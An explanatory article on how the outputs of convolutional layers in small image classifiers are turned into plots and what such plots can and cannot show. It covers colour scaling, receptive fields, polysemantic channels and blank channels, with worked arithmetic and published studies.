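# Plotting the outputs of convolutional layers to see what a small image classifier has learned

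## How the output of a convolutional layer becomes a picture

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog". Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers. Each of the early layers turns its input into a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers, which becomes the input to the next layer. These grids keep the layout of the picture, so the top left corner of a grid corresponds to the top left corner of the picture. Anyone can therefore colour each cell according to its number and look at the result, as people who build, teach or study these networks routinely do. *ActiVis* (2017), a paper about a tool for exploring large networks, lists showing each layer's filters or activations as a common way to interpret such networks.

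Such plots are very easy to make, and textbooks infer a lot from them, for instance that early layers detect edges and later ones respond to parts of animals. How well the plots support these conclusions depends partly on how people make them. Turning the network's numbers into coloured squares takes several steps, and some of those steps discard information that a viewer might assume is still there.

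### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour picture as three grids, for red, green and blue. The course notes for Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the network as a single function from raw pixels to class scores. The network computes the scores by arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the computer runs labelled examples through the network, measures how wrong the scores are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

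In a small classifier, most of that arithmetic happens in convolutional layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, usually three by three. The layer places a filter over the top left corner of its input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and records the sum. Then it moves the filter along by one column and repeats, row after row, until it has covered the input. The sums from one filter form a new grid, called a channel or feature map, so a layer with 32 filters outputs 32 channels.

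If the input itself has several channels, as a colour photograph does, the filter has a separate grid of weights for each of them and adds everything together. The output at row i and column j of channel k is

y(i, j, k) = b(k) + Σ w(u, v, c, k) · x(i + u, j + v, c)

where x is the input, w the weights of filter k, and b(k) a constant, the bias, that training also sets. The sum runs over the filter's rows u, its columns v and the input channels c. Strictly speaking this operation is a cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that the difference has no effect on a trained network's outputs, since training would just arrive at the flipped weights. The chapter also gives the size of the output. A 3×3 filter fits into a 180×180 picture at 178 positions in each direction,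 so the grid shrinks by two rows and two columns unless someone pads the picture's border.

After the convolution, the network applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, y), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the positive ones alone. The value that a layer outputs at one position of one channel is called an activation, and in most small networks that means the value after ReLU. Wits University's online demonstration *Inside a convolutional network* lets visitors switch ReLU off, and explains that two convolutions with nothing non-linear between them are equivalent to one, so the second layer adds nothing.

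Many networks then shrink each channel by pooling. The usual version, max pooling, divides the channel into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the largest of the four values in each. The result still shows that a filter matched somewhere in a block, but not exactly where. Average pooling keeps the mean of each block instead.

A few rounds of convolution, ReLU and pooling leave a stack of many small grids. The last step is to turn these into class scores. Small networks often do this by averaging each grid to a single number and taking a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. The softmax function can then rescale the sums into scores that add up to one. One small network of this kind, the digit classifier that opens the *Image classification* chapter of Deep Learning with Python, has three convolutional layers and 372,234 weights and biases, and it labels 99.1% of its test digits correctly.

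### An edge worked by hand

Suppose a picture is six by six pixels, with three black columns (0) on the left and three white columns (1) on the right. The filter's columns hold the weights −1, 0 and 1, and its bias is zero.

```
image            filter         output

0 0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1      -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1                     0 3 3 0
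0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
```

In its leftmost position, the filter covers three black columns, and every product is zero. One step to the right, it covers two black columns and one white one. The white column lies under the weights of 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. After another step, the filter covers one black column and two white ones. The middle column lies under weights of 0, so the sum is still 3. In the last position, all three columns are white, and the left column's −3 cancels the right column's +3. Every row of the output is therefore 0, 3, 3, 0. Drawn as a picture, the output is a bright vertical bar on a dark background, located where the input changes from black to white. The bar is two squares wide because the filter straddles that boundary in two positions.

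If the colours are swapped, so that white is on the left, the same arithmetic gives 0, −3, −3, 0, and ReLU turns the whole channel to zero. The plot is blank, as it would be for an all-black or all-white picture, even though the edge is as sharp as before. A horizontal edge also leaves the channel blank, because in each row the pixels under the filter's left and right columns are equally bright, so their contributions cancel.

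Dive into Deep Learning implements a similar example in code, using a picture with a black band down the middle and a filter with only two weights, 1 and −1. The output is 1 at the edge from white to black, −1 at the edge from black to white and 0 elsewhere. If the picture is turned on its side, the output is 0 everywhere. The book then trains a new filter, starting from random weights, to reproduce the first filter's output for the upright picture. After ten rounds of adjustment, the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93 in one of the book's four versions of the code. Training can therefore produce an edge filter that nobody designed, though the training target here was the edge map itself, whereas a classifier is given only class labels.

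Pooling can hide the bar. If the 4×4 output is divided into 2×2 blocks, each block contains one column of zeros and one column of threes. Max pooling keeps a 3 from every block, so the pooled channel is a 2×2 grid of identical 3s, which appears as a flat square with no visible line. Average pooling also gives a uniform grid, at 1.5. Some information about the edge remains, since a blank picture would have produced zeros at this stage. Whether the line stays visible depends on how the edge lines up with the blocks. If the white region began one column further left, each row of the output would read 3, 3, 0, 0, and max pooling would reduce it to 3, 0, keeping the contrast.

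### Capturing every layer and drawing every channel

Most tutorials follow a procedure from *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook by François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library. Its chapter "Interpreting what ConvNets learn" uses a network that the reader has already trained on a small set of 2,000 photographs to tell cats from dogs. The network reaches a test accuracy of about 84%. It has five convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters, and max pooling after each of the first four.

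| Convolutional layer | Channels | Size of each channel | Size after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 178×178 | 89×89 |
| Second | 64 | 87×87 | 43×43 |
| Third | 128 | 41×41 | 20×20 |
| Fourth | 256 | 18×18 | 9×9 |
| Fifth | 512 | 7×7 | no max pooling |

The input photograph is 180×180 pixels in three colours, or 97,200 numbers. The first layer turns these into just over a million numbers. By the fifth layer, the count has fallen to 25,088, spread over 512 channels of 49 values each. The network then averages each channel to a single number and combines the averages into one output. One output is enough for two classes because a high value can stand for one animal and a low value for the other.

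To make the plots, the code first loads the trained network and a cat photograph that was not in the training set, and resizes the photograph to fit the network's input. It then builds a second model from the same layers and weights. The original model returns only the final score, while the second returns the output of every convolutional and pooling layer, nine arrays in all. The photograph passes through the second model once, without changing any weights.

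The first layer outputs an array of numbers 178 high, 178 wide and 32 deep. The code slices it along its depth into 32 grids, one per channel, converts each grid to colours, and sets them side by side in rows of sixteen. It does the same for the other eight arrays, so one photograph yields 1,472 channel plots on nine large sheets. A channel's position on its sheet has no meaning, and training the same network again should produce different channels, because training starts from random weights.

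The plots quickly get coarser in deeper layers. If a channel of the fifth layer is enlarged to the size of the photograph, each of its squares covers a patch about 26 pixels across, and the number in that square depends on an even larger region. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (2018) recommends looking at activations directly in the early layers because the grids there are still large enough not to look blocky. The paper plots the 32 channels of its second layer for a single cell, each in its own hue, and also merges the channels of each of the first four layers into one image per layer. Merging saves the viewer from scanning dozens of small plots but hides which channel contributed what.

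### What the colour scale does to the numbers

An activation is a bare number with no upper limit and no natural colour, so whoever makes the plot has to decide which number gets which shade. Chollet's code decides separately for every channel. It subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread around the mean), multiplies by 64 and adds 128. Anything that ends up below 0 or above 255 it clips to those limits. With a for the activation, m for the mean and s for the standard deviation, the brightness is

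p = 128 + 64 · (a − m) / s

and a colour map then turns p into a shade between dark purple and yellow.

The recipe works well on the bar from the worked example. Half the values are zeros and half are threes, so m = 1.5 and s = 1.5, and the zeros come out at 64 and the threes at 192. If the filter's weights were 300 times smaller, the output rows would read 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0, with m = 0.005 and s = 0.005, and the brightness values would still be 64 and 192. Weights large enough to give 0, 10, 10, 0 would also produce the same picture. This happens with any pattern, because multiplying all the activations in a channel by a positive constant multiplies m and s by the same constant, which cancels in the fraction. Adding a constant to every activation also leaves the picture unchanged, because the subtraction removes it.

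So a viewer of these sheets cannot compare the strength of two channels, or even of one channel on two photographs. If a channel responds strongly to a cat and a thousand times more weakly to a dog, in the same pattern, the two plots match. (Whether a strong channel has any influence on the score is another question again.)

The code leaves a channel unchanged if all its values are zero, and such a channel appears in the darkest shade. In any other channel, the formula sets the brightness of a zero. For example, if a channel of the fifth layer has one activation of 10, one of 5 and 47 zeros, the zeros come out at about 115, near the middle of the scale. "No response" can therefore be dark purple in one square of the sheet and blue-green in the next. In the same channel, 5 and 10 both lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so both are clipped to 255 and the plot does not show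 that one is double the other. The formula fails on the pooled grid of 3s, where the code divides zero by zero because every value equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero.

Scaling each channel separately makes faint patterns visible, which is usually what a person browsing 1,472 small pictures wants, so none of this is an ordinary programming mistake. The Wits University demonstration has a switch for the same kind of stretching, with a note that it is only "a display choice" and leaves the numbers in the network unchanged. *Interpreting what convnets learn*, from the book's R edition, *Deep Learning with R*, drops the mean and standard deviation and spreads the colours over each channel's range, from its lowest value to its highest. This avoids clipping, and drawing all-zero channels in plain grey removes the confusion about blank squares, but a peak of 0.01 still looks like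 a peak of 10.

The alternative is to use one colour scale for many channels. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) scales every channel in a layer between the smallest and largest values found across all its channels and all the images under study, so equal colours mean equal activations. However, a single very strong channel can make most of the layer look dark, and faint channels can disappear. On a scale from 0 to 10 with 256 shades, each shade spans about 0.04, so a channel that peaks at 0.01 looks the same as one that is zero throughout. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a teaching tool that displays a ten-class network in a web browser, lets the viewer choose from a menu which group of layers shares a colour range.

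Even on a shared scale, channel plots are hard to compare by eye. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues argue that people are poor at comparing magnitudes across many images side by side. Their tool mostly replaces the plots with one summary number per channel, such as the average size of its activations, and shows a channel's plot only when someone clicks on its entry. Summary numbers seem better for finding which channels respond most to a photograph, though printing the range next to each plot would already help. Scaling each channel separately is fine for seeing where in the photograph a channel responds.

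The values can be plotted either before or after ReLU. Chollet's plots show them after, because the network applies ReLU inside the convolutional layer, as the copy of the book's code on CoCalc shows. This is defensible, since the rest of the network receives the values after ReLU, but it loses information. In the worked example, the channel for the reversed edge contains a bar of −3s before ReLU and only zeros afterwards, so only the earlier plot distinguishes a picture with the opposite edge from a picture with no edge. Wang and colleagues treat convolution and ReLU as separate layers and plot both, on a scale from red to blue with white at zero, so that the sign of every value stays visible. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues compute their summaries from the values before ReLU, because different non-linear functions would otherwise affect the comparison. With a recipe like Chollet's, which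 moves the mean of each channel to the middle of the scale, a plot made before ReLU would lose much of its advantage, because the viewer could not tell which shade stands for zero.

### Pictures that resemble channel plots

Textbooks and papers also print three other kinds of picture next to channel plots, and these show different things. A plot of filter weights shows the learned weights themselves and involves no photograph. It is easiest to read in the first layer, where each filter has just three grids, one per colour, while a filter in the fifth layer of Chollet's network has 256. Feature visualisation produces an artificial image. In the version that *Deep Learning with Python* demonstrates on a larger network, the computer starts from faint random noise and changes the pixels over 30 steps to raise the average activation of one chosen channel. A class heatmap marks the regions of a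 photograph that count towards one class. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) describes a form of heatmap that multiplies each channel in the last convolutional layer by the weight connecting it to that class, then adds the results together.

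## What a channel plot can and cannot determine

With a sensible colour scale, a channel plot accurately shows numbers that a layer has computed. People usually want to learn more from it, such as what the channel detects or why the network labelled a photograph a cat. The network's arithmetic limits how far a plot can support such conclusions, and most of these limits are easy to work out by hand.

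### How much of the photograph one square depends on

An activation depends only on one region of the photograph, called its receptive field. In the first layer of a network with 3×3 filters, this region is 3 pixels wide. It grows with depth, because each activation in a later layer combines several activations from the layer before.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the size by working backwards from a single activation. Suppose a layer's filter or pooling block is k cells wide and moves s cells at each step. To compute n neighbouring outputs in a row, the layer needs k input cells for the first output and s new cells for each of the others, which makes

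k + (n − 1) · s = s · n + (k − s)

cells in total. Starting from n = 1, the rule has to be applied once per layer until it reaches the photograph. A 3×3 convolution has k = 3 and s = 1, so it adds 2 to the count. Max pooling in two-by-two blocks has k = 2 and s = 2, so it doubles the count. ReLU works on one cell at a time and changes nothing. For the fifth convolutional layer of the cat-and-dog network in *Deep Learning with Python*, the count runs 1, 3, 6, 8, 16, 18, 36, 38, 76, 78.

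| Convolutional layer | Width of receptive field | Share of the 180×180 photograph | Distance between neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 pixels | 0.03% | 1 pixel |
| Second | 8 pixels | 0.2% | 2 pixels |
| Third | 18 pixels | 1% | 4 pixels |
| Fourth | 38 pixels | 4.5% | 8 pixels |
| Fifth | 78 pixels | 19% | 16 pixels |

These sizes rule out some interpretations of a plot. If a cat's eye is 25 pixels across, no channel in the first three layers can detect the whole eye. A bright spot over the eye in a second-layer plot must be a response to something that fits into 8 pixels, perhaps part of the rim. But the receptive field is only an upper limit on the size of what a channel detects. Depending on its weights, a fifth-layer channel may respond only to a small patch of fur texture within its 78-pixel field.

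Deep plots also show location less accurately than they appear to. Neighbouring squares in the fifth layer have receptive fields 16 pixels apart, so two squares side by side share 62 of their 78 columns, and one small object can brighten several squares. Stretching the 7×7 plot over the photograph also puts the outer squares in the wrong place. The top left square covers the first 26 pixels in each direction, so its centre is 13 pixels from the edges, but the centre of its receptive field is 39 pixels from them. The bottom six rows and the rightmost six columns of the photograph have no effect on the fifth layer or the class score, because the second and third pooling steps receive grids with an odd number of rows and columns (87 and 41) and drop the last row and column.

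### Different patches with the same activation

The receptive field determines which pixels can affect an activation, but not the values of those pixels. Here are two patches that the edge filter from the worked example, with −1, 0 and 1 in its columns, might cover.

```
faint edge         single bright pixel

0   0   0.2        0   0   0
0   0   0.2        0   0   0.6
0   0   0.2        0   0   0
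```

The first patch contains a faint but complete vertical edge and gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The second contains one fairly bright pixel and no line, and also gives 0.6. The values in the middle column don't affect the output, because their weights are zero. Brightening the whole patch by the same amount has no effect either, because the weights in the two outer columns cancel.

A viewer needs to look at the neighbouring squares to tell the single pixel from a long edge. On a black background, the pixel produces a bar one square wide and three squares tall after ReLU, while the edge produces a bar two squares wide that runs along its whole length. Even the complete plot, however, does not determine the photograph. A first-layer channel of the cat-and-dog network has 178 × 178 = 31,684 values, and the photograph has 97,200. Before ReLU, each channel value is a weighted sum of pixel values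 plus a constant, so there are at least 97,200 − 31,684 = 65,516 independent ways to change the pixel values slightly without changing the channel.

For a first-layer channel, one can look up the 27 weights and work out which patches would give a high value. This is much harder in the fifth layer, where each filter has 2,304 weights that multiply the outputs of other filters rather than pixels. So in practice people look at what lies under the bright squares. If these are on the cat's ears, calling the channel an "ear detector" is a guess, because it could equally be responding to a pointed outline or to the contrast between dark fur and a pale wall.

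### Scale and influence

The size of a channel's activations is partly arbitrary, and no choice of colours can fix this, not even a shared colour scale. If we multiply all of a channel's weights and its bias by 10, every value before ReLU becomes ten times larger, and so does every value after it, because max(0, 10y) = 10 · max(0, y). Max pooling and average pooling preserve the factor of 10. If we then divide the next layer's weights for this channel by 10, the two changes cancel. Where the next layer used to compute 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, it now computes 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. The new network gives every photograph the same scores as the old one, but on a shared scale one of its channels is ten times brighter.

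Every channel that feeds into another layer could have its own scale factor. These factors aren't completely random after training, because the weights start at similar small sizes and change in small steps. But I know of nothing in ordinary training that would make an activation of 3 mean the same thing in two channels.

 

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone can observe every activation and weight in a hidden layer, but working out what the values represent is difficult and requires context from the rest of the network.

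Brightness is also a poor guide to how much a channel matters for the score. The last step of the cat-and-dog network, which combines the averages of the 512 fifth-layer channels, makes this easy to check. Here w(k) is the weight of channel k and b is a bias:

score = b + Σ w(k) · average of channel k

Suppose one channel averages 4 and has a weight of 0.01, while another averages 0.5 and has a weight of −2. The first adds 0.04 to the score and the second subtracts 1, so the dimmer channel has 25 times as much influence, in the opposite direction. The product of average and weight does not depend on the channel's arbitrary scale, since multiplying the first channel's average by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 gives 40 × 0.001, which is also 0.04.

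A channel can have a large product of average activation and weight without helping to separate cats from dogs. For example, a channel that averages 4 on every photograph, with a weight of 2, adds 8 to every score. The product also doesn't depend on where the activations occur. A channel with a single activation of 24.5 and 48 zeros has the same average as one with 0.5 everywhere, although the first plot has a bright spot and the second is uniform.

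In earlier layers there is no single weight that gives a channel's effect on the score, because the channel acts through all the layers after it. A common estimate of this effect multiplies the activation by its gradient, the rate at which the score would change if the activation rose slightly. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses this estimate on InceptionV1, a much larger photo classifier, and notes that the relationship is linear only in the layer just before the class scores. In earlier layers, the estimate can be badly wrong. If a later layer computes max(0, a − 5) and the activation a is 6, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 6, but setting a to zero would lower the output by only 1, from 1 to 0. Ablation measures that change directly by replacing the channel with a neutral value and running the network again.

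### Features shared between channels

Training does not require each feature to have its own channel. For example, a layer with two channels, A and B, could represent three features if whiskers raise A by 1, wheels raise B by 1, and leaves raise both.

| The patch contains | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 0 |
| A wheel | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Whiskers and a wheel | 1 | 1 |

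Channel A is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things, and a viewer who has only seen it on cats would mistake it for a whisker detector. The layer represents leaves, but a viewer looking for a leaf channel will not find one because no channel responds only to leaves. The last two rows are identical, but this causes the network few problems if whiskers and wheels rarely appear in the same patch.

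Researchers call this arrangement superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as representing more features than there are dimensions. At any one position in a convolutional layer, the number of dimensions is the number of channels. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a colour example that also uses negative values. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. Any mixture of at most two of the colours has its own pair of numbers, but a mixture of all three can have the same pair as another mixture. A dark red at a third of full strength gives (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon pink made from full red and two thirds each of green and blue. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.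 Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for layers with d channels and suitably spread directions, a simple readout can identify any set of up to on the order of √d active features, even though the total number of features exceeds d.

The clearest examples of polysemantic channels come from networks much larger than the cat-and-dog classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that the channel isn't responding to some subtle property they share.

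Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the same suspicion by tracing a channel's inputs. They studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, another large network, trained on photographs in a thousand classes. Its channel 1660 matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". If a shared shape were responsible, mostly the same channels in the previous layer should drive it in both cases. The similarity was only 0.47, on a measure where 1 means that those channels contribute in identical proportions. The researchers then split channel 1660 in two, giving one copy the connections that mattered for clocks and the other those that mattered for cauliflowers. They added a third channel to correct for double counting, so that the network's output stayed the same.

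Hesse and colleagues did this for every channel in the layer that met their criterion. On images of the first class, the copy meant for that class averaged 114% of the original activation and the other copy averaged −9%. On images of the second class, the matching copy averaged 125% and the other −21%. This is good evidence that the two responses have largely separate causes inside the network, rather than being one pattern with two names. However, they set the thresholds by hand, used class labels to stand for concepts, and tested only the last layer, where they expected the method to work best.

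The opposite case, one feature spread over many channels, seems to be common. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) studied AlexNet, an older photo classifier with five convolutional layers, using over 60,000 images labelled for objects, parts, colours and other concepts. For each of the 682 concepts whose labels mark exact pixels, they found the channel in each layer whose strongest activations best matched those pixels. They also trained a weighted combination of all the layer's channels to match the same pixels. On images held back from training, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. When the task was only to tell whether an image contained the concept, the combination did at least as well for between 85% and 90% of concepts in every layer. Performance on this second task levelled off at around 50 fifth-layer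 channels for most kinds of concept, but at only about 15 for scenes.

A combination of channels has more weights to adjust than a single channel, but it does not always give a better result on new images. Most of the failures were concepts with few training examples, where the extra weights led to overfitting. The experiment is less informative about how the network uses the information. In Shi and colleagues' grading of evidence, a successful readout supports only a fairly weak claim, and stronger claims require altering the feature and measuring the effect.

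Fong and Vedaldi also found that about 15% of first-layer channels were each the best single match for at least 20 concepts, though I would not draw strong conclusions from this number.

With 682 concepts and 64 channels, each channel had to cover about 11 on average. Some of this sharing is also harmless. One fifth-layer channel responds to sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detects the torso of a grazing animal.

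A channel can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough channels to give each feature its own. Suppose whiskers add 1 to both channels A and B, while wheels add 1 to A and subtract 1 from B. Both channels respond to both features, but adding or subtracting the channels separates the features: A + B is 2 for whiskers and 0 for wheels, and A − B is 0 for whiskers and 2 for wheels. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features rather than by what single neurons respond to. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes two other causes of polysemantic neurons, non-linear representations and representations that do not consist of separate features.

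A small classifier with 512 channels and only two classes won't necessarily have a separate channel for each feature. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a small network, not an image classifier, with 16 neurons in its first layer and only 8 features to represent. Each feature could have had its own neuron, but training still produced overlapping, polysemantic codes. The paper suggests that this happened because there are many more ways to do the task with overlapping codes than without them, so training is more likely to find one. This one small example doesn't show how often the same thing happens in convolutional layers.

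### One photograph at a time

Every channel plot shows the response to a single input. *Activation Atlases* calls this a major weakness of visualising activations, because one input doesn't give an overview of what the network responds to. The article's method collects activations from a million photographs, one random position from each, then groups similar activations and generates an artificial image for each group. The result still covers only the kinds of photographs in the sample.

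Looking at more plots helps, but rare responses are easy to miss. Suppose that a channel responds to clocks and cauliflowers, and that one photograph in a thousand shows a cauliflower. Someone who plots the channel for 20 random photographs has about a 2% chance of seeing a cauliflower, and would need about 3,000 photographs for a 95% chance. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that the number of channels makes direct viewing difficult even for a single input. Plotting every layer of the cat-and-dog network for all of its 2,000 training photographs would produce 2.9 million plots. A computer can make the task manageable by sorting the photographs by how strongly they activate a channel, but the top photographs tend to make the channel look more reliable than it is. Fong and Vedaldi found that even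 the best single channel for a concept often had no activation above the threshold they used on images that contained the concept.

A blank plot may mean either that the channel is dead, outputting zero for every input tried, or that it responds to something missing from the photograph.

Naming a channel with some confidence can take several kinds of evidence. Olah and colleagues offer seven to support their claim that certain channels in InceptionV1 detect curves. These include the photographs that activate the channels most, artificial curves drawn at many angles, and rotated photographs, which gradually stop activating one curve channel and begin to activate the next. The researchers also traced the weights going into and out of the channels, and set weights by hand to build working imitations of them. None of the seven is a plot of one channel's output for one photograph, and the researchers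 still allow that the channels may respond to something else on rare occasions.

### Readings that survive

Brightness comparisons within a single channel are reliable. The same calculation produces every square in a channel from a different patch, so if two squares differ in brightness, their patches must differ in some way that affects the channel. In networks that pad the border, this fails for squares whose receptive fields include padding. Comparisons of one channel across two photographs are also reliable, provided both plots use the same colour range. Rescaling the channel would multiply all these values by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

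Plots can also disprove some claims that they could never prove. A single photograph can show that a channel does not respond only to eyes, if the channel is bright at a position whose receptive field contains no eye. It can also show that the channel does not respond to all eyes, if an eye is in full view and the channel stays at zero. In the last convolutional layer of a network like Chollet's, anyone who has the final weights can also calculate exactly how much each channel adds to the score for that photograph, which the plot alone does not show.

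A careful caption for a fourth-layer plot might read, "On this photograph, the channel responded most strongly to patches 38 pixels wide that include the cat's ears." Calling the channel an ear detector would require many more photographs, including some with pointed shapes that are not ears. Claiming that the network recognised the cat by its ears would require changing the channel's output, or the ears in the photograph, and checking whether the cat score changed.

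## What viewers report from small photo classifiers

People who plot every channel of a small photo classifier usually describe a similar progression. In the first layers they can still recognise the photograph, with edges or certain colours standing out. In deeper layers they see coarse, patchy grids that are hard to match to anything in the photograph. Several of these reports repeat what Chollet wrote about the cat-and-dog network in *Deep Learning with Python*, in one case almost word for word, so they are less independent than they look.

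### From edges to blotches

Chollet first plots one channel, the sixth of the first convolutional layer, for his photograph of a cat. He writes that it "appears to encode a diagonal edge detector". The guess is plausible, because a 3×3 filter has room for little more than a diagonal edge, but it rests on one photograph. If the guess is right, turning the photograph by 45 degrees should make its diagonal edges fade from the plot, because they would become horizontal or vertical.

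Johnson and Larson, in lecture notes for Southern Methodist University, repeat the exercise with a photograph of a dog. They use an older version of the network, which has four convolutional layers and takes 150×150-pixel photographs. They also find a diagonal edge detector in the first layer, in the thirtieth of its 32 channels. A third account, datos.gob.es' *Visualizing what convnets learn*, is a notebook with the R code from the first edition of Chollet's book, which also uses the older network and a photograph of a cat. It describes the fifth channel of the first layer as some sort of edge detector and the seventh as picking up the iris of the cat's eye.

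The iris interpretation is too strong. A first-layer activation depends on a patch 3 pixels wide, so unless the iris is that small, the channel can only be responding to a colour or a change in brightness that also occurs in the iris. Chollet calls another first-layer channel of the older network a "bright green dot" detector, which is more consistent with the patch size, though he adds that it would be useful for encoding cat eyes.

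Chollet's general observations after plotting all the channels appear in full in the R edition of *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes the first layer as a collection of edge detectors whose activations keep almost all the information in the photograph. This is plausible because the layer computes 32 sums from the 27 numbers in each 3×3 patch of a colour photograph. Before ReLU, these sums are enough to recover the patch exactly if 27 of the filters are independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). ReLU then removes the negative sums, but the overlap between patches probably makes up for much of the loss.

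Chollet finds the activations in higher layers more abstract and harder to interpret, and writes that they begin to encode concepts such as "cat ear" and "cat eye". He doesn't say which layer or channels he means. Only the fifth layer, which has 512 channels, has receptive fields large enough, at 78 pixels, to contain an ear 40 pixels wide.

Other viewers agree that the later plots are hard to read. Johnson and Larson write that the later layers keep very little of the dog's original form. *Interpretability*, a reader's notes on the same chapter, describes the deeper features as blurrier and more general. Some of this blur comes from the small size of the grids, which the designer fixes before training starts. The grids in the older network's last convolutional layer are 15×15.

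### The claim that depth discards detail

Chollet draws a much broader conclusion from the plots. He argues that as a photograph passes through the layers, the activations carry less information about how this particular cat looks and more about its class. He calls the network an "information distillation pipeline" and thinks all deep neural networks work this way. He compares this to human memory, noting that people have seen thousands of bicycles but few can draw one accurately.

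The plots show only that a person finds it harder to recognise one cat in the later layers of one network. The information about the cat may still be there. If someone shuffled the pixels of a cat photograph in a known order, nobody would recognise the cat, but a computer could restore the picture perfectly.

Counting the numbers in each layer better supports the first half of the claim. The photograph has 97,200 numbers, and every layer up to the second pooling layer outputs more than that. The third pooling layer outputs 51,200 and the fourth only 20,736. The fifth convolutional layer's only input is those 20,736 numbers, so there are at least 76,464 independent ways to change the pixels slightly without changing any of that layer's plots. Some detail must therefore be lost. But the same count would apply to a network with random weights, and it doesn't show whether the lost detail is what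 a person would call the cat's appearance.

The second half, about class information, needs rewording before anyone can test it. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot add information about the class that was not already in the photograph. In later layers, however, a larger share of the remaining information may concern the class, or a simple calculation may extract the class information more easily.

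Plots for one cat cannot show either kind of growth, because they don't show which activations would differ for a dog. The network's accuracy is better evidence. The network labels about 84% of test photographs correctly using only a weighted sum of the fifth layer's channel averages, so the class must be fairly easy to read from that layer. Showing that the class is harder to read from earlier layers would require training a similar simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each of them.

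### Blank channels

Chollet reports that every channel of the first layer responds to the cat, but more and more channels are blank in later layers. He explains that a blank channel encodes a pattern that isn't in the photograph.

He gives no numbers, but Johnson and Larson report that two of the 128 channels in the third pooling layer, less than 2%, were blank for their photograph of a dog. *Interpretability* contains more accidental evidence. The older plotting code divides by each channel's standard deviation without checking for blank channels, and when the reader ran it on the four convolutional layers, Python printed a warning about an invalid division. At least one of the 352 channels must therefore have had the same value everywhere, almost certainly zero. Python normally prints such a warning only once, however many times the division fails, so it doesn't show how many channels were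 blank.

Even if the share of blank channels does rise with depth, the smaller grids in later layers could explain part of the rise. If every channel in the newer cat-and-dog network were above zero at a random 1% of its positions, a first-layer channel, with 31,684 positions, would almost never be blank. About 4% of channels would be blank in the fourth layer, where each has 324 positions, and about 61% in the fifth, where each has 49. Real activations cluster together, which changes these percentages. But a small grid still has fewer chances to contain a non-zero value, so more blank channels don't necessarily mean that the later channels respond to rarer patterns.

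Measuring the share of zeros among all activations avoids this problem, because that share doesn't depend on grid size in the same way. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) used 50,000 photographs to measure this share in VGG-16, a much larger photo classifier with 13 convolutional layers. Pooling separates the layers into five groups.

| Group of convolutional layers in VGG-16 | Average share of zeros in each layer |
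|---|---|
| First | 47%, 31% |
| Second | 34%, 52% |
| Third | 48%, 49%, 70% |
| Fourth | 65%, 71%, 87% |
| Fifth | 77%, 80%, 93% |

The share roughly doubles from the first layer to the last, which supports Chollet's general impression, but it falls at several points in between. These are also shares of zeros, not of blank channels. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, each channel has 14 × 14 = 196 values for a standard-size photograph, so a channel with 93% zeros still has about 13 values above zero.

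The share of zeros does not rise steadily with depth in every convolutional classifier. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) examines ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which consist of blocks of two or three convolutional layers, with a shortcut that carries each block's input past those layers. The layers inside a block produced more zeros than the layer at its end, so the share goes up and down within the network.

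Some of the blank channels could also be dead, which is a fault of training, and finding them requires counting zeros over many photographs. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) describes a suitable measure, the share of exact zeros in each channel after ReLU across all training images and positions. Only a channel that is dead on the whole training set would score 100%, so one that happens to be blank for a single cat would score lower. Hu and colleagues found 631 channels and neurons in VGG-16 that were zero more than 90% of the time. Some of these may respond to something rare, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

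### One channel across many pictures

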